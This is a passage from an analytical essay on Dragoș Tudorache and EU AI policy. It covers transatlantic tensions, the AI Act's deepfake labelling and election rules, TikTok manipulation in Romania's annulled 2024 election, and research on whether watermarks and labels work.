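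Better evidence could come from comparing companies inside the EU once the high-risk rules apply. The critics would have a good case if investment in recruitment software, which is high-risk, fell in Europe but not in Britain or the United States, while investment in factory inspection software held steady. Tudorache would have a good case if companies in sandboxes reached the market faster than similar companies outside the sandboxes, or if customers bought more AI because they trusted it. It would also matter whether Chinese developers changed the products they sell outside Europe to meet EU rules.

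This evidence will be slow to arrive because in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying enforcement of the high-risk rules until late 2027, as part of a package to simplify digital law. The proposal was a political concession to the critics, but it doesn't show that they were right about the costs.

Tudorache still defends the Act. In the May 2026 interview reproduced by Burcă, he pointed out that makers of cars, aircraft and medicines innovate under strict rules. The comparison shows that rules and innovation can coexist, but not that these particular rules are cheap to comply with, or that a small European company can bear them as easily as a large American one.

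### Allies after 2024

Tudorache's plan required democracies to work together, but they have increasingly acted separately on AI. Ministers in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council met six times between 2021 and 2024, and no later meeting is known. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The German Marshall Fund reported that US Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio denounced the decision as an attack on American companies.

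The United States and Europe still have some common ground. Calcara and Schott (2025) called for Washington and the Commission to coordinate their controls on China's access to advanced chips. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara (2026) listed the unpredictability of American policy and European countries' positions on China among the barriers to closer cooperation on AI. He saw better prospects for cooperation on older types of chip, where interests overlap more.

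On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. On 30 June the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul published *Europa riscă să fie deconectată de la inteligența artificială* (2026), in which a vice-president of the Greens in the European Parliament warned that America could switch off the world's AI and that Europe risked becoming a "digital colony" between the United States and China. The article may or may not have been a response to the Anthropic case.

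In 2021 Tudorache listed coercion through technological dependence among the dangers that a transatlantic partnership would prevent. The June episode showed that Europeans can also be dependent on the United States. The episode fits better with his October 2021 speech, in which he asked Washington to consult its allies and said he wanted a Europe "equipped politically and technologically to defend itself".

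The United States has also begun to talk to China directly. According to Axios, in September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that President Trump, after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Such talks could reduce the risk of an accident or a misunderstanding, which an alliance of democracies could not do alone. But they also allow the two governments to settle matters that affect Europe without European participation.

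No public comment by Tudorache on the export controls or the US-China talks has been found. CSIS interviewed him again after he left Parliament, in *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*, and lists the topics as the AI Act's timetable, innovation, the EU's AI Office and energy. The May 2026 interview took place before the Anthropic episode. His post covers relations with both countries, so he has reason to be discreet.

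He did discuss the United States in that interview, saying that it now promotes voluntary promises by companies instead of binding rules. He said Europeans should feel safer than Americans because they can challenge an algorithm's wrong decisions. In 2022 he had treated the difference between European and American law as a matter of tradition that common standards could bridge, but four years later he was using it to explain why Europe needed its own law.

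## What did Tudorache want done about AI-enabled disinformation?

Tudorache wanted people to know when AI had made what they were seeing or hearing, and he supported stricter rules for AI used to sway votes. In his 2022 interview with CSIS, he placed deepfakes on the third level of his pyramid of risk, below the banned and high-risk uses. Developers of AI on that level mainly have to be open about it. He was describing the Commission's proposal, which used deepfakes as its example for that level, and did not say whether he agreed with it.

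Earlier that year, he and his fellow rapporteur Benifei had asked for more in their first draft of Parliament's position on the AI Act, published in April 2022. They proposed that AI that makes deepfakes of real people, or writes news or opinion articles with little human input, should meet the high-risk requirements as well as the transparency rules. They also added to the high-risk list AI that parties and candidates use to influence voters. The draft was a joint text, so it doesn't show what Tudorache alone preferred.

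### Disinformation as a matter of defence

On 15 April 2021, six days before the Commission proposed the Act, Tudorache said at a joint hearing of AIDA and Parliament's committee on foreign interference that "AI-powered attacks on democracy can be even more devastating than conventional attacks" (European Parliament, *MEPs discuss the impact of AI and tech developments on democracy*, 2021). He wanted the EU to treat them accordingly in its defence policy and its work with NATO. He also asked for better cybersecurity, education to help citizens resist false news, and "cutting-edge tools" against such attacks.

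Tudorache did not explain what treating disinformation like a conventional attack would involve. Allies could share intelligence about a foreign campaign, but it is less clear what an army could do about a false video that citizens are sharing with one another.

Some experts at the hearing gave reasons to doubt that foreign attacks were the main problem. Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory said that domestic actors carried out the vast majority of online disinformation and political interference. He said foreign operators could plant an idea, which local politicians then spread until nobody remembered its source. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University said that fake news made up only 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media consumption. Anna Bulakh, who ran a company working on disinformation, was more worried about synthetic media and wanted international agreement on how to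 mark it.

The European Parliament working paper on the hearing also included statements by the political groups. The Socialists and Democrats wanted some AI for "democratic processes" on the high-risk list. Renew Europe, Tudorache's group, asked only that developers and users of AI that could influence elections follow ethical principles. A year later, Tudorache and Benifei proposed binding duties.

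### What Parliament won and lost

In June 2023 Parliament voted to leave deepfakes under the transparency rules, but it added two entries to the high-risk list: AI intended to influence votes, and the recommender systems that choose which posts each user sees on the largest social media platforms. Members also wanted whoever published a deepfake to name its maker where possible.

In the trilogues, Parliament kept the entry on votes but lost the entry on recommender systems and the rule on naming the maker. The negotiators also agreed to require machine-readable marks in AI output, which the Commission had not proposed.

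Under Article 50(2) of the final rules, a company that supplies a voice generator must mark its audio so that software can detect it as artificial, though the mark may be inaudible. Under Article 50(4), a campaign agency that uses the generator to clone a rival candidate's voice must tell listeners that the recording is a deepfake. Satirists and artists must also disclose their deepfakes, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A private person who makes a deepfake for fun has no duty to disclose it.

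Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers the agency's tools if they are meant to influence how people vote. The supplier of a chatbot built to persuade undecided voters would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements. The list would not cover software that plans a candidate's bus tour, because voters never see its output.

Tudorache went through these layers on a podcast on 23 May 2024, two weeks before the European elections. The hosts asked whether the EU should ban Voice Engine, an OpenAI model that can imitate a voice from a 15-second sample, as manipulative AI. OpenAI had held back the model's full release because of the elections due that year. Tudorache declined to classify it because he was not the regulator. In the transcript of One Decision's *Iran, Surprise UK Elections, AI* (2024), he says that OpenAI would have to disclose how it had trained the model. Anyone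 selling a tool that imitates people would have "to label, to watermark the content", and the high-risk duties would apply to anyone who used the model to "influence or manipulate elections".

High-risk is an odd category for manipulation, because a company may sell a high-risk system once it meets the requirements. The Act separately bans AI that distorts people's decisions through deception and causes significant harm. Tudorache did not discuss that ban in his answer, but it might cover a tool built to trick voters.

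None of these duties applied in time for the 2024 elections. The duty to disclose deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026, as did the marking duty for generators released since then. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving older generators until February 2027 and postponing the high-risk requirements for vote-persuasion software until December 2027. Members of the European Parliament backed postponing some of the rules, according to the Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

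The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections. In March 2024, the Commission used that law to ask them to label deepfakes before the European Parliament elections, DW reported in *EU asks Facebook, TikTok to identify and label AI deepfakes* (2024).

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been polling in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the court annulled the whole election.

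Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the accusations were unsubstantiated. The court did not examine that claim. In *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), it declared the case inadmissible, mainly because the right to free elections he relied on covers legislatures and not a presidency like Romania's.

The use of coordinated accounts is the best-documented part of the campaign. Romanian intelligence reported that 25,000 TikTok accounts became active two weeks before the vote, and that another 797 dating from 2016 had been revived, according to Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*. TikTok later disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to post comments in favour of Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating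 TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The two counts may overlap.

A recommender system shows more people the videos that seem popular, so thousands of accounts that comment on the same video can push it to real users who have never heard of the candidate. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, called this a sophisticated campaign to manipulate TikTok's algorithm.

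According to the intelligence notes, one account also paid $381,000 to influencers who promoted Georgescu. He had declared no campaign spending. Romania's defence council accused TikTok of giving him preferential treatment because his videos did not carry the label that Romanian law requires for election material. The label would have identified the videos as campaign material, not as AI-generated.

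According to the Romanian journalist Dragu, TikTok's representatives told members of the European Parliament that the company had removed two networks supporting Georgescu, one of them linked to Russia, only five days after the first round. But in May 2025, Šlerka wrote in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* that nobody had yet proved the Russian influence that the intelligence services had suggested.

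There is much less evidence of AI-generated material. Dobrescu (2025) reports in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* that the Constitutional Court referred to the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". However, neither her summary of the ruling nor the Strasbourg judges' summary mentions any deepfakes. The Romanian judges may have meant automated accounts or TikTok's recommender system, which is itself a form of AI.

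If the AI Act had been fully in force, it would have covered little of this.

| Method | Duty under the AI Act | Law that fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts | Marking, if AI wrote the comments | Digital Services Act |
| Paid influencers | None for videos that people made themselves | Election and advertising law |
| TikTok's recommendations | No high-risk duties, because TikTok did not build the system to influence votes | Digital Services Act |
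| Deepfakes, if there were any | Marking by the supplier, disclosure by the campaign | AI Act |

Parliament wanted recommender systems listed as high-risk, but lost that entry in the trilogues. It would have been more useful here than any label, because TikTok would have had to document its recommender and manage its risks. This might have duplicated the Digital Services Act, which already requires large platforms to examine how their recommender systems affect elections.

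That law has been slow to produce results. The Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in December 2024 and was still collecting data in January 2026. Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, complained that Europe needed rapid responses instead of findings after the event. Romania's own authorities asked the Commission for help with the platforms only after the first round, according to Lupu (2026), in *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024*.

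The May 2025 rerun, won by Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, is a better example of what labels are for. The interior ministry warned of AI-made disinformation on TikTok meant to discredit a candidate, according to headlines collected by Informat.ro. Other fakes copied the pages of the broadcaster Antena 3 to announce that politicians were under arrest.

No comment by Tudorache on the annulment has been found. He had left Parliament by then, and his next employer, the Commission, was soon investigating TikTok. In the May 2026 discussion with young people that Burcă reproduced, Tudorache criticised social media platforms but did not mention the election.

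EU institutions have since turned their attention to the methods used in Romania. Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Parliament adopted recommendations on protecting democracy from foreign interference and platform manipulation, by 420 votes to 220 with 26 abstentions. In November the Commission began consulting on new election guidelines for platforms. The guidelines include measures to make recommender systems safer, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026).

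### Can labels work against people who ignore them?

Labelling rules restrict honest users most, because a foreign intelligence service will not disclose its deepfakes. It can download a model, delete the code that adds the mark and publish through false accounts. It might also argue that the military exclusion puts its system outside the Act.

Watermarks from commercial generators can also be removed. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, attacked seven image watermarking methods without needing to know how each one worked. After the attack, even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43 percent of images. Before the 2024 elections, European fact-checkers had warned in EFCSN's *AI@EUElections* (2024) that neither watermarks nor detection tools were foolproof, though they said records of where content came from could help.

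People may also believe a label and still be influenced. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference, although nearly all of those readers believed it. This finding is less damaging to Tudorache's case than it seems, because an argument can be sound even if AI wrote it. A forged confession, by contrast, is worthless once people know it is forged, but Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that forged confessions still swayed many viewers who had accepted a warning that the video was fake.

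The best reply is that marks help platforms even when voters ignore them. Software can check every upload for a mark and slow the spread of a fake before many people see it. Most people who make a fake on impulse will use a popular app and won't bother to remove the mark. Broadcasters can also sign their genuine footage with a tamper-evident record of its origin. If Antena 3 signed its videos, TikTok could check whether a clip about arrested politicians came from the channel.

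This works only if platforms read the marks. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with its origin data attached to eight large platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. The AI Act requires suppliers to add marks but does not require platforms to show them, so whether viewers see them depends on how firmly the Commission enforces the Digital Services Act.

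Even if platforms cooperated fully, unmarked content could still be fake. If voters get used to seeing labels on fakes, they may trust an unlabelled fake more, which would help the covert actors whom Tudorache wanted to treat as a defence problem. Signed footage carries less of this risk because it gives voters a reason to trust a genuine video and does not depend on forgers being honest.
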